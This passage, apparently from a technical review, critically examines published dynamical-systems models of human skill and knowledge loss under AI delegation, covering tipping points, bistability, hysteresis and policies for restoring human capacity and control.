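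Battu measured none of the parameters and says that the figures illustrate the mechanism and are not calibrated estimates. The state z = 0 is an absence of adaptive capacity, which is different from AI control. A ministry in that state could still overrule its AI system on routine cases, but it would lose effective control when something unfamiliar happened and its staff could not work out an alternative.

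### Shared knowledge

In Battu's model, a team loses its own ability. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models the loss of a community's general knowledge, which nobody experiences as their own loss. The state variable is the stock of that knowledge, and the driver is the accuracy of AI advice about each person's particular situation.

To invest well, for example, a person needs general knowledge of how bonds and shares work and specific knowledge of how much risk they can bear. Each kind of knowledge makes the other more useful. People usually learn both at once, so someone who studies their own finances also adds a little to what the community knows. They have no reason to take this contribution into account, because the benefit goes to other people.

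An AI agent that chooses a portfolio to suit a person's circumstances gives that person less reason to study. Each individual makes better decisions with it, at least for a while. But people put in less effort, so the community learns less and later generations start with less general knowledge. Those generations also put in less effort, because general knowledge makes effort more worthwhile.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that if effort responds strongly enough to its rewards, there can be two stable states, one with a high level of general knowledge and one with none, which they call knowledge collapse. More accurate AI enlarges the basin of the collapsed state, and above a certain accuracy the high state disappears and every starting point leads to collapse. Better sharing of what people learn shrinks that basin.

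A small example, not taken from the paper, shows why the responsiveness of effort matters. Let G be general knowledge and A the accuracy of the AI, both from 0 to 1. Suppose the return on effort is 2(1 − A)G, so it rises with G and falls as the AI improves. Let effort be this return raised to the power k, capped at 1, and let G move towards the level of effort. The number k is the *elasticity* of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when its return changes by 1%.

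With k = 2, the high state is G = 1 and the threshold is G = 1/(4(1 − A)²), which rises from 0.25 without AI to 0.44 at A = 0.25 and reaches the high state at A = 0.5. Beyond that, G falls to zero. With k = 1/2, the only stable state stays at G = 1 until A = 0.5, then declines gradually, to 0.8 at A = 0.6 and 0.4 at A = 0.8. It also recovers gradually if A falls. In this example, two stable states require an elasticity above 1, because only then does effort fall faster than knowledge when knowledge is scarce.

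Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, give a simplified version of the model in their appraisal of it. Their equation for next period's knowledge is

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe(A, G)

where δ is the rate at which general knowledge is lost, e is average effort, and λ is how much effort adds to the common stock. They argue that if the two kinds of knowledge strongly complement each other and effort is elastic enough, the right-hand side can form an S-shaped curve in G. The model then has a knowledge-rich state and a knowledge-poor state, with an unstable threshold between them. The picture is the same as in the original, except that the lower state need not be at zero. It is a sketch, though, and Kallel and El Louadi leave the formal derivation to the original paper.

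They call the elasticity of effort the pivotal unknown and point out that the original paper does not estimate it. They define it as the response of effort to the AI's accuracy, but whether there are two stable states at a given accuracy depends on how effort responds to general knowledge. For two to exist, λ times that response must exceed δ over some range of G, which is the same condition as for the lake. In the small example one number, k, sets both responses, but they could differ in reality. Programmers might stop working problems out for themselves as soon as a good AI is available, yet hardly vary their effort with how much their profession knows. A large measured response to AI would then not imply a fold.

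The available data concern contributions to public knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that questions on Stack Overflow, the main public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. People may have stopped reasoning about these problems, or they may have moved that reasoning to private chats and company wikis. Even a real fall in effort would show only that effort responds to AI. If people spend the saved effort on harder problems and publish what they learn, general knowledge might grow, which Kallel and El Louadi regard as a possible refutation of the mechanism.

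One of their objections is that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly address this in an extension in which AI systems generate data without human effort. The model's qualitative results still hold as long as such data are an imperfect substitute for what people learn, but the collapsed state then contains some general knowledge. This matters because AI systems now help with research. A community in that state might know a fair amount, nearly all of it discovered by AI, which is closer to the AI-control regime than a state with no general knowledge.

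The MIT Stone Center, the paper's publisher, summarises the proposed policy as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge above the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. In a model of this type, a moratorium works because the threshold is lower without AI. In the small example, a community at G = 0.35 would decline with AI of accuracy 0.25 and recover without AI. At G = 0.2 it would decline either way.

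### Human intelligence

The model of Jolakoski and colleagues has two human state variables. *Fluid intelligence*, X, is the ability to reason about new problems, and *crystallised intelligence*, Y, is acquired knowledge and skill. Both use the IQ scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Machine capability is a third variable, but it changes so quickly in the model that it is always at its ceiling, K₀ + 0.220X + 0.312Y. The driver K₀ is the part of that ceiling that doesn't depend on X or Y.

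In the version with the fold, AI weakens one link, the contribution of reasoning to knowledge:

dX/dt = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

dY/dt = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161X(1 − 1.5H)

H is a switch, like the one in the lake model, that rises from 0 to 1 as machine capability grows relative to a combined score for X and Y. Without AI, H is 0 and people settle at X = 87.7 and Y = 104.5.

As K₀ rises, H rises and reasoning adds less to knowledge. Y falls, which lowers X, and lower human scores raise the ratio of machine to human capability, so H rises further. At K₀ = 11.98 the stable point meets a *saddle* and both vanish, at X = 50.9 and Y = 32.6. A saddle is the two-variable counterpart of the hilltop, and it attracts the system along some directions and repels it along others. By then AI has cut reasoning's contribution to knowledge by about 64%. The frontier AI model that Jolakoski and colleagues used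 as their reference scored about 52 on the scale for machine capability, so K₀ = 12 is a moderate improvement on it.

A system with a fold is bistable only if it also has a second stable state. Jolakoski and colleagues report that no equilibrium with positive Y remains beyond the fold. Solving their printed equations without requiring Y to be positive gives a third equilibrium, which is stable. It first appears at K₀ of about 8.75, and at K₀ = 12 it lies at about X = 33 and Y = −2.5. The equations therefore have two stable states for K₀ between 8.75 and 11.98, and the hysteresis loop closes.

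But the lower state can't be interpreted as a human score. Its crystallised intelligence is close to or below zero, more than six standard deviations below average. Jolakoski and colleagues treat scores from 40 to 140 as interpretable, and the fold is outside that range. The model therefore supports the claim that a stable state can disappear, but it can't be used to predict what replaces that state or how far K₀ would have to be reduced. The value 8.75 depends on how the equations behave where they no longer describe human beings.

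The fold also depends on a strong assumption that, with very capable AI, more reasoning leads to less knowledge, because the factor 1 − 1.5H becomes negative when H exceeds two thirds. With a factor of 1 − H, where AI can at most cancel the contribution of reasoning, Jolakoski and colleagues find no fold before machine capability reaches 100, the level of a well-educated adult. As the coefficient on H increases from 1, the fold first appears at 1.234.

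Even that figure depends on the share of knowledge that people would maintain without any fluid reasoning, which has not been measured. The share is 13% in the main version. Raising it to 30% would increase the required number to 1.87, and lowering it to zero would reduce the required number to 0.89, so a fold would be possible without reasoning ever becoming harmful.

Jolakoski and colleagues chose the human coefficients to produce a plausible path of ageing, with fluid intelligence falling from 100 to 88 between the ages of 20 and 60 and crystallised intelligence rising to 105. They describe these endpoints as boundary conditions, not population estimates. The reference score for AI comes from test results, but combining them required choices about which abilities to count. The ratio of machine to human capability is 0.54 in the main version and ranges from 0.52 to 0.72 under the alternatives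 they tried. The fold depends on the strength of AI's effects on people, which they varied instead of estimating. They say they know of no multi-year record of cognition under sustained AI use that would allow an estimate.

The model's slow recovery is a further difficulty. When K₀ is 2 below the fold, a small disturbance takes about 28 years to shrink to a third of its size, and very close to the fold it takes 431 years. Machine capability changes within months, so a diagram that holds it fixed would not describe actual people. With other values of the AI effects, the resting point still exists but becomes unstable, and the two kinds of intelligence rise and fall around it in a cycle of about 31 years. A model with one state variable could not produce this cycle.

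### AI capability

*A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* (2026), a preprint that adapts an equation from climate modelling, contains a clearer case of a fold without a second state. The variable X, originally a temperature, now stands for AI capability:

dX/dt = F − aX(1 − pX)(1 − qX)

The driver F is the outside inputs that push AI progress forward, such as computing power, data and investment. Multiplying out the brackets gives a term −aX for the obstacles that slow progress, a term in X² for feedback such as AI helping to build better AI, and a negative term in X³ for limits that appear at high capability. The parameter q, which is smaller than p, determines whether those limits exist.

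If q = 0, the X³ term disappears. Take a = 1 and p = 2/3. At F = 0, capability settles at X = 0 if it starts below a threshold of 1.5 and grows without limit if it starts above it. As F increases, the stable state rises until it meets the threshold at X = 0.75, when F = 0.375. Past this fold, X becomes infinite in a finite time. The model has a fold but only one stable state, so it has no hysteresis loop.

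If q = 1/3, there is a second stable state. The outward fold moves to F = 0.289, where X jumps from 0.63 to 3.23. Bringing F back to zero lowers X only to 3. The return fold is at F = −0.289, which F can't reach because computing power and investment can't be negative, so the loop doesn't close. The resting states at F = 0 are X = 0 and X = 1/q for every permitted p and q, so in this equation capability never falls back once it has jumped, even if F returns to zero. The preprint treats F as an input that increases over time and doesn't defend this permanence as a claim about AI, so it seems fair to treat it as a property inherited from the equation.

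A bounded jump is hard to distinguish from a runaway using data on early growth. The preprint gives an example with p = 0.95 and q = 0.001, where the upper state is near 1,000. With the push held constant just past the fold, the unbounded version becomes infinite after 11.396 units of time. The bounded version reaches about 333 after 11.404 units, and its growth slows only later.

*A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* contains no measured parameters. It describes X as an idealised variable rather than an empirically calibrated measure of AI, and says the equation isn't derived from the engineering of AI systems. Its two states differ in how capable AI is, not in who makes the decisions, so a society could keep effective control at X = 3 or lose it at X = 0.6.

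If capability changed in this way, it would be a poor slow driver for a model of human control. It would change slowly for years, which might make the frozen diagram, drawn with capability held fixed, look reliable. It would then change fastest just after passing its own fold. Institutions that had kept up until then would quickly fall far behind, and society could pass the outward fold for human control, if there is one, during the jump.

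## Published models with two stable states or a threshold, but no fold

In the models with a fold, the state in which people keep their abilities disappears once AI use or AI capability passes a certain level. In two other models of skill and delegation, that state lasts until the AI matches a fully skilled person, and a dependent state exists alongside it throughout. Before then, better AI makes the human state easier to leave. Two further papers describe thresholds in models that have only one stable state at a time.

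### Skill and delegation that respond to each other

Battu treats AI use as a driver set from outside. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi make it a second state variable that responds to results. A learner faces many similar tasks, does some alone and hands the rest to an AI. Let s be the learner's skill, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. Let x be the delegation share, and K the AI's skill on the same scale as s. In these letters, the model is

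ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − x)(1 − s) − Δxs]

dx/dt = vx(1 − x)[(1 − s)² − (1 − K)²]

Skill grows through practice on the tasks the learner keeps and decays through lack of practice on the others. The parameter Δ sets how strong this decay is. The terms (1 − s)² and (1 − K)² measure how far the learner's work and the AI's work fall short of perfect. Delegation therefore rises while the AI is better than the learner and falls while the learner is better, at a speed set by v. The learner makes this comparison correctly, and nobody manipulates it.

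If x stays fixed, only the skill equation matters, and skill always settles at

s = (1 − x)/(1 − x + Δx)

With Δ = 2, the stable level of skill is 0.82 for someone who delegates 10% of tasks, 0.54 at 30% and 0.33 at 50%. Each delegation share has one stable level, and a learner who cuts delegation back to 10% returns to 0.82.

Once delegation responds to results, there are two stable states, one where the learner is fully skilled and delegates nothing and one where the learner has no skill and delegates everything. A saddle lies between them, where skill equals the AI's skill K and the delegation share is (1 − K)/(1 − K + ΔK). The paper's default values of K = 0.5, Δ = 2 and v = 3 put the saddle at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation share of one third. The separatrix runs through the saddle and rises with skill, so more skilled learners can delegate more before they tip into the state with no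 skill.

Near the saddle, a small difference in initial delegation can lead to a very different outcome. For example, two learners both start with a skill of 0.5, but one delegates 30% of tasks and the other 36%. Integrating the equations over ten units of time gives the first learner a skill above 0.7, with 4% of tasks delegated, and the second a skill of 0.2, with 93% delegated.

A learner with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 30% of tasks would improve to 0.54 if that share stayed fixed. With adaptive delegation, the same learner improves only to about 0.43. The AI is still better at that point, so delegation keeps rising, and skill then declines towards zero.

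### What better AI does to the boundary

Huang and Vishnoi prove that both states remain stable at every K strictly between 0 and 1, and that raising K lowers the separatrix at every level of skill. The table tracks the saddle for Δ = 2 and v = 3. Its last column gives the time a fully skilled learner who has begun to delegate a small share of work needs to cut that share to about a third of its starting value.

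| AI skill K | Delegation share at the saddle | Time to undo a little delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54% | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 18% | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 33 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 3,300 |

Because the separatrix rises with skill, anyone less skilled than the AI tips at or below the share in the middle column. At K = 0.9, every learner with a skill below 0.9 tips if they delegate more than about 5% of tasks. The fully skilled state still exists, but hardly anyone who uses the AI regularly would end up there.

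Better AI can also hide the loss for longer. The learner with a skill of 0.4 does better at first with the AI than without it, but Huang and Vishnoi prove that this advantage ends for good by the time the same learner, practising alone, would have reached the AI's skill. Solving the skill equation with x = 0 puts this time at 0.74 units for K = 0.5 and 10.9 units for K = 0.9, so the longest the advantage could last is about fifteen times as long with the better AI.

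The skilled state survives up to K = 1 because a fully skilled learner's work has no shortfall, so no imperfect AI can do better. Huang and Vishnoi note that the shortfall may include time and effort as well as accuracy, but they keep it at zero for a fully skilled person. This is implausible for effort, since even an excellent translator saves time by letting a machine do the first draft. Suppose that delegating also saves effort worth c, so that the bracket in the delegation equation becomes (1 − s)² − (1 − K)² + c. For a fully skilled learner the bracket is c − (1 − K)², which turns positive when K exceeds 1 − √c. With c = 0.04, the skilled state loses its stability at K = 0.8. In one of the paper's variants, learners act on the skill they believe the AI has, and overestimating that skill similarly favours dependence by enlarging the basin of the dependent state.

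In another variant, learners also gain skill by studying what the AI produces. In the dependent state they still delegate everything, but they keep a skill of βK/(β + Δ), where β is the strength of this kind of learning. With β = 1, Δ = 2 and K = 0.9, that skill is 0.3. Huang and Vishnoi show the two states in simulations of this variant and don't claim a general proof.

### The enrichment paradox

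*The enrichment paradox*, by Park, Kim and Han, has the same two state variables and adds social pressure. In the same letters, its equations are

ds/dt = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − x) − βsx

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[γ(K − s) + δx]

Here α is the rate of learning and β the rate of forgetting. The constant ε = 0.01 lets people learn a little even from zero skill. The parameter γ sets how strongly delegation rises when the AI is better than people, and δ sets how strongly it rises because others delegate.

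The model has three corner states. The autonomous state, with full skill and no delegation, is stable when K is below 1. The dependent state, with no skill and full delegation, is stable at every K. The third, with neither skill nor delegation, is unstable, and when ε is above zero it is not an equilibrium because people start to learn. When K is below 1, a saddle separates the autonomous and dependent states. As K rises towards 1, the saddle moves towards the autonomous state, and at K = 1 it meets that state in a transcritical bifurcation like the one in Noy-Meir's pasture model. When K is above 1, every path leads to the dependent state.

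Social pressure keeps the dependent state stable even at K = 0, so a population in which everyone delegates would keep delegating to an AI that can do nothing. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, by contrast, the basin of the dependent state shrinks to zero as K approaches 0.

Park and colleagues also call the dependent state nearly absorbing, meaning that a population that enters it almost never leaves. Their supplement gives a time of about 2,000 units to relearn half of full skill from zero with all AI removed. But solving their skill equation with x = 0, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01 gives about 92 units, and a sensitivity analysis in the same paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 for that ε. Relearning is slow in this model, but about twenty times faster than the supplement states. The delegation equation creates a stronger trap, because people who regain the use of AI while they are still less skilled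 than it is start delegating again.

### Why the simulation collapses before K = 1

If the equations lose the autonomous state only at K = 1, capability should be able to stay high until then. Park and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 agents, who delegate with a probability that changes over time. Average human capability in the simulation stays above 0.80 while K is below 0.80, then falls to 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at K = 0.90 and 0.045 at K = 0.95. They place the critical value K* at about 0.85, where capability falls most steeply. In their tests with other parameters, K* ranges from roughly 0.82 to 0.92.

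Their explanation is that random fluctuations push agents over the separatrix before the bifurcation. Such noise-induced tipping is possible in any model with a shrinking basin, but the agents' starting point may explain as much. They begin with an average skill of 0.80 and a delegation share of 10%. If α = β and γ = δ, the saddle at K = 0.85 has a skill of 0.92 and a delegation share of 7%. The agents therefore start with less skill and more delegation than at the saddle, and in these equations every such point leads to dependence, even without randomness.

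Two other results in the paper support this reading. In a supplementary diagram, a population that starts with a skill of 0.95 and 2% delegation keeps its capability near 1 as K rises towards 1. The paper also reports that the equations predict losses of capability 46–152% larger than the simulation does, because some simulated agents delegate little and stay skilled. If randomness were the main cause of collapse, the simulation would probably give the larger losses.

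The value 0.85 therefore depends on how skilled people are, and how much they already delegate, when AI of that capability arrives. The exact number can't be recovered from the equations, because the simulation also uses a scope parameter (the fraction of tasks that AI can perform, set at 0.7) that doesn't appear in them.

### The benchmark table

Park and colleagues estimate K for real AI models by dividing each model's test score by an expert's score, capping the ratio at 1, and averaging over four tests: a broad academic exam (MMLU), short programming problems (HumanEval), the US medical licensing exam and the bar exam. Their estimates are 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4 (both from March 2023), 0.94 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 (April 2025). By these estimates, AI passed the critical value with GPT-4.

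GPT-4's margin over K* is 0.01, while K* varies by 0.1 between parameter settings. Park and colleagues add that a disputed bar exam result would lower GPT-4's score to 0.83. That score is also an average of very different results, including 0.67 on programming and 1.00 on the medical exam. If programmers and doctors lose their skills separately, each profession should have its own K instead of the average.

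For later models the margin is clearer, but the tests are less informative. GPT-4.1 already reaches the cap on two of the four, so those two could hardly distinguish it from any model released since. The cap also prevents the table from showing a K above 1, where the equations lose the autonomous state. Taken literally, the medical column would put doctors at that point as early as March 2023, but an exam with fixed questions is not medical practice, and Park and colleagues say that such scores should count as upper bounds.

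They also note that a calculator is close to perfect at arithmetic but has not caused a general collapse of skill, and they attribute this to its narrow scope and to weak social pressure to use it. A high K is therefore not enough to cause such a collapse, but the table contains no measure of scope or social pressure for any AI model. They describe K* as a hypothesis derived from the model, and their fits to data on skill loss are evidence about the rate of forgetting, not about whether two states exist.

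### A threshold that the equations do not contain

*Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, by Wu and colleagues, describes three regimes and a transcritical bifurcation between growth and degeneration. The state variables are human cognitive capacity H, the quality of shared data Q and model capability M. The driver u is the degree to which people offload thinking to AI. After substituting the paper's formulas for the amount of AI-generated content, the equations are

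dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r₁

dQ/dt = cH − dαuM + r₂

dM/dt = eQ − fαβuM + r₃

The r terms are outside help, such as education and data curation, and the other letters are positive constants.

For a fixed u, every term is a constant or a constant times one variable, so the system is linear. Setting the three rates to zero gives one value of H from the first equation, then one value of M from the second and one of Q from the third. The model has only one equilibrium for each u, so it cannot have a transcritical bifurcation, which requires two equilibria that meet.

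The equilibrium is also stable for every u above zero. H approaches its resting value at the rate bu. Small disturbances of Q and M then change at rates λ that satisfy

λ² + fαβuλ + edαu = 0

Both coefficients after λ² are positive, so both roots have a negative real part and the disturbances die out. At u = 0 there is no equilibrium, because people never lose capacity and H grows without limit. For small positive u, the paper's "enhancement regime" is a long rise towards a distant equilibrium.

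Wu and colleagues use a simulation to locate the critical value of u as the point where the resting value of Q changes fastest. In the exact solution, the resting value of Q is a constant plus another constant divided by u, so it changes fastest at the smallest u and more slowly as u increases. A point of fastest change inside the range would have to come from something else, perhaps from runs that stopped before the system had settled.

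The missing ingredient is the one that separates the two versions of Huang and Vishnoi's model, because Wu and colleagues also hold delegation fixed. Suppose instead that people offload more as their own capacity declines, for example with u = 1/(1 + H²), and leave out the outside help. The first equation becomes

dH/dt = H(aH − b)/(1 + H²)

Capacity now falls to zero if it starts below b/a and grows without limit if it starts above. The outcome depends on history, even though the original equation was linear.

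### Work, free-riding and model collapse

*Model collapse* is the deterioration of AI models trained on the output of earlier models. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, study it with a game in which people meet in pairs to produce something together. Each person can do the work personally, do nothing or use AI. Personal work adds b/2 to each partner's payoff and subtracts c_h from the worker's. Using AI subtracts a smaller amount, c_a, from the user's payoff but adds (b − my)/2 to each partner's, where y is the share of people who use AI and m is the strength of model collapse. People gradually copy whichever strategy has the higher payoff.

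A person therefore gains b/2 − c_h from working, zero from doing nothing, and (b − my)/2 − c_a from using AI. AI use spreads until its gain is no higher than the better of the other two, or until everyone uses it. Since the gain from AI falls steadily as y rises, this happens at only one value of y. The supplement lists five possible equilibria and the conditions under which each is stable, and these conditions never overlap. Two stable states would require delegation to make further delegation more attractive, but in this game it makes further delegation less attractive.

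In the paper's example for valuable work, b = 4.5, c_h = 2 and c_a = 1.5. Everyone uses AI if m is below 1. Above 1, a share 1/m uses it, so at m = 2 half the population uses AI and half works personally. The AI share falls continuously from 100% as m rises past 1 and returns along the same path when m falls, so the model has a threshold but no hysteresis loop.

The game also has a jump without bistability. If b falls from 4.1 to 3.9 with m = 2, working personally stops being worthwhile. The share of AI users falls only from 50% to 45%, but everyone else goes from working to doing nothing. If b returns to 4.1, they go back to work, but this can take a long time. The ratio of workers to non-workers shrinks to about a third every 20 units of time at b = 3.9 and grows back at the same rate at b = 4.1. After 200 units at the lower value, it takes another 200 to restore the old ratio, and someone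 who watched for only 50 would conclude that the loss was permanent.

Baumann and colleagues extend the game to two tasks and assume habits so strong that people use one strategy for both. One task is busy-work that nobody would do without AI, and the other is work that people would do anyway. In their example, the share of people who do the work themselves falls linearly from 60% to zero as busy-work rises from zero to 56% of everyone's time. This version doesn't have two stable states at once either.

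Baumann and colleagues prove that wherever personal work and AI use coexist in a stable mixture, everyone would have been better off if AI had never arrived. In the example with m = 2, AI's arrival lowers the average gain from 2.5 to 2.25. At these values, AI use gives a higher payoff than personal work when fewer than half of the population use AI, and a lower one when more than half do. The even split is therefore the only stable state, even though everyone would be better off without AI. A one-off campaign to work without AI would fade, while a lasting change in costs would shift the outcome.

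### A human state that survives but is easy to leave

If human control behaved like the skilled state in the models of Huang and Vishnoi and of Park and colleagues, the risk of losing it would rise continuously as its basin shrank. There would be no capability level below which society was safe and above which control was lost. How fast the risk rose would depend on the size of the shocks, which neither model provides any information about.

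In Park's delegation equation, even if everyone is fully skilled, delegation can only grow once x exceeds γ(1 − K)/δ, which equals 1 − K when γ = δ. Suppose that a fully skilled society which delegates nothing suffers one shock a year, such as a staff shortage, a war or a fashion for automation. Each shock makes people delegate a random extra share of their tasks, 2% on average, with large shocks exponentially rarer than small ones. These numbers are invented for illustration. If society recovers fully between shocks, the average wait until one exceeds the limit is roughly as follows.

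| AI capability K | Share beyond which delegation only grows | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 15% | 1,800 years |
| 0.90 | 10% | 150 years |
| 0.95 | 5% | 12 years |
| 0.98 | 2% | 3 years |

The true waits in this model would be shorter, because some smaller shocks lead to dependence when skill declines while delegation is up. Recovery also slows as K rises, so the shocks of successive years would add up. No equilibrium appears or disappears in the table. A regulator looking for the capability level at which human control ceases to exist would find it at K = 1, long after the danger had become practically certain.

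The resting state also gives no warning in these two models. The human state is at full skill and zero delegation whether K is 0.3 or 0.98, and only the time people take to undo a small increase in delegation changes with K. In Battu's model, by contrast, capacity declines visibly before the fold.

Lowering K after the loss would help only in some cases. In Park's model the dependent state is stable at every K, so making AI worse doesn't by itself bring back a population that has reached that state. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the separatrix passes through any non-extreme mix of skill and delegation at some K. A learner who has not yet lost all skill would therefore recover if the AI became bad enough, but the longer the decline had gone on, the worse the AI would have to be.

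It is doubtful that these results carry over to society, because neither model has a stable state with moderate delegation, and in their human state people use no AI at all. A society that kept control would presumably still delegate a great deal. Wang's *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance* also starts from an AI-free state, but its high-reliance trap first appears at a fold, so the two states coexist only under some conditions. The minimal model of delegation is closer to real use in this respect, since its lower state has some delegation whenever there is outside pressure.

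The other reason is that Huang and Vishnoi's learners don't influence one another, so a population of them would have no common tipping point. As AI improved, people with different skills and habits would cross their own boundaries at different times, and average skill could decline smoothly even though each person's loss was hard to reverse. For a country to tip as a whole, one person's delegation would have to make others more likely to delegate, as it does through δ in Park's model. Nobody has measured how strong that effect is for decisions that matter to control.

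## What widens or narrows the hysteresis loop, and the routes back

If people lost control to AI, the width of the hysteresis loop would determine how far outside conditions had to go back before people regained it. The models give different widths, which the table compares, with the shallow lake for reference. The last column shows how far the driver would have to fall from the value at which the first state disappeared to bring that state back.

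| Model | Driver | First state ends at | Second state ends at | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow lake, b = 0.52 | Nutrient load | 0.0735 | 0.0196 | 73% |
| Minimal model, r = 3 | Outside pressure | – | – | No loop |
| Minimal model, r = 3.6 | Outside pressure | 0.108 | 0.089 | 18% |
| Minimal model, r = 5 | Outside pressure | 0.065 | Below zero | Does not close |
| Jolakoski and colleagues | Base level of AI capability | 11.98 | 8.75 | 27% |
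| Battu | AI use | 0.583 | Never | Does not close |
| *The enrichment paradox* | AI capability | 1 | Never | Does not close |
| Baumann and colleagues | Strength of model collapse | – | – | No loop |

The percentages don't rank the models by danger. The 27% is a fraction of a test score, which is harder to interpret than a fraction of a nutrient load, and it describes a return from a state that no human population could be in.

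In some models, the loop doesn't close because of an assumption about how recovery starts. In Battu's model, capacity grows only from existing capacity, and in *The enrichment paradox*, social pressure keeps people delegating.

### Why the width has no single value

In the minimal model, the required cut depends only on r/b, the ratio of self-reinforcement to the reclaim rate. The next table gives the cut for several ratios. For ratios above 4, where no cut is enough, it instead gives the share of delegated decisions that people would have to take back all at once at zero pressure, and the lasting rise in the reclaim rate that would make the upper state disappear at zero pressure.

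| r/b | Cut in pressure | Decisions to take back at once | Rise in reclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 7% | – | – |
| 3.6 | 18% | – | – |
| 3.8 | 52% | – | – |
| 3.9 | 74% | – | – |
| 4.2 | Not enough | 36% | 5% |
| 5 | Not enough | 62% | 25% |
| 8 | Not enough | 83% | 100% |

Raising the ratio by 8%, from 3.6 to 3.9, increases the required cut from 18% to 74%. Estimates of social feedbacks are rarely accurate to 8%, and nobody has estimated this one. So even someone who accepts the model can't yet say how wide the loop is for human control.

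The loop's width also measures only how hard it is to restore human control by cutting pressure, so a loop that doesn't close can be easier to escape than a wide one that does. At a ratio of 4.2, no cut in pressure restores human control, but a 5% rise in the reclaim rate does. Battu's loop doesn't close either, but its recovery threshold without AI is only 0.046, so a fairly small investment in training could get a team past it.

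### Three routes back

To return to human control, people can reverse the driver, push the state across the unstable threshold, or change the feedbacks. The minimal model with r = 5, b = 1 and zero pressure shows how the last two work when reversing the driver has failed. Society starts at a delegation share x of 0.72, and the threshold is at 0.28.

A push has to bring x below 0.28, but it need not be sudden. Between 0.28 and 0.72, x tends to climb back at a speed that peaks at 0.13 per unit of time, near x = 0.54. A steady campaign that takes back more than that, on top of ordinary reclaiming, will eventually bring x below 0.28. A campaign that takes back only 0.10 per unit of time stalls at x = 0.64, and x returns to 0.72 when the campaign ends. Because x falls during the first months of both campaigns, an early fall doesn't show whether a campaign will succeed.

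To change the feedbacks, people could raise b above 1.25 or lower r below 4. Keeping trained staff on hand or giving citizens a right to a human decision would raise b. Requiring suppliers to go on dealing with human buyers would lower r, because one firm's delegation would then put less pressure on the next. The change can be temporary, since b can return to 1 once x is below 0.28. Integrating the equation gives the time people would have to keep it up:

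- about 9.6 units of time with b at 1.3
- about 3.0 units with b at 1.5
- about 1.2 units with b at 2

If people take five years on average to reclaim a decision, these times are 48, 15 and 6 years. A reform that only just exceeds the requirement would have to stay in place through several generations of politicians.

Battu proves the equivalent result for adaptive capacity: after AI use has returned to zero, a team below the threshold recovers only if somebody invests directly in its capacity or temporarily changes the conditions so that the threshold drops below the team's current capacity. In his model, a limit on AI changes a, a redesigned interface changes α, protected practice time raises s, and apprenticeship raises η or adds to capacity directly. With his numbers, a team at z = 0.03 would recover if η rose from 4 to about 6.1, or if exploration s rose from 0.85 to 0.90. At z = 0.01,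 η would have to reach almost 18, or s would have to reach 0.96.

If the driver is AI capability, reversing it is the weakest route back, because nobody has recorded a general decline in what the best AI systems can do. That leaves pushes and changed feedbacks. In the minimal model, though, the driver is the pressure to delegate, and legislatures can reverse the legal part of it. Even a partial reversal makes the other routes easier. If the pressure falls from 0.05 to zero, a push has to bring x below 0.28 instead of 0.20, and b has to rise by 25% instead of 30%.

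The cost of each handover also matters. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, trained a supervising program on a simulated project that could switch between human direction and an autonomous AI. When they raised the fee for switching, the program used human direction less if the project had begun under AI and more if it had begun under a human. The simulation has no pair of stable states, so the switching cost alone made the outcome depend on the starting mode. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 75% to 125% of the baseline cut the share of time under human direction from 76.0% to 13.7% in projects that began under AI.

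### The time left after a fold

For a limited time after a system passes the outward fold, reversing the driver is enough to bring back the first state, as it was for the lake when its load rose to 0.10.

In Battu's model the length of this window follows from the equation. At full AI use, exploration s is 0.25, and with his parameters

dz/dt = −z(z² − z + 0.75)

Integrating this gives 5.1 units of time for z to fall from 0.954, the high state without AI, to 0.046, the recovery threshold without AI. One unit is the time in which unused capacity shrinks to about a third. If that takes two years, people have about ten years in which dropping AI altogether would still restore their capacity. The loss is easy to see for most of that time, because z halves after 1.2 units.

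The window for turning back depends on how far past the fold people go and how far back they can return. At an AI use of 0.8 it lasts 7.9 units, and at 0.6, just past the fold at 0.583, it lasts about 32. If a profession went from an AI use of 0.4 to full use and could later return only to 0.4, it would start at z = 0.80 and have to turn back before z = 0.20. That leaves 2.6 units, about half as long.

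Those figures assume that AI use jumps up and down at once. For a driver that drifts past a fold and slowly returns, Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived a simple condition. The system avoids tipping if

d · R · t² ≤ 16

Here R is the driver's largest overshoot past the fold, and t is the time the driver spends beyond the fold. d describes how quickly the system slows down near the fold. It equals the square of the return rate divided by the remaining distance to the fold, where the return rate is one divided by the return time. Quadrupling the overshoot halves the permitted time.

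For Battu's model d is 2.4, so R · t² can be at most about 6.7. A smooth excursion can spend up to 20 time units beyond the fold without tipping if AI use peaks at 0.60, and up to 10 if it peaks at 0.65. The limit at 0.60 is shorter than the 32 units above because AI use comes back gradually, and the recovery threshold is still close to 0.5 when AI use recrosses the fold.

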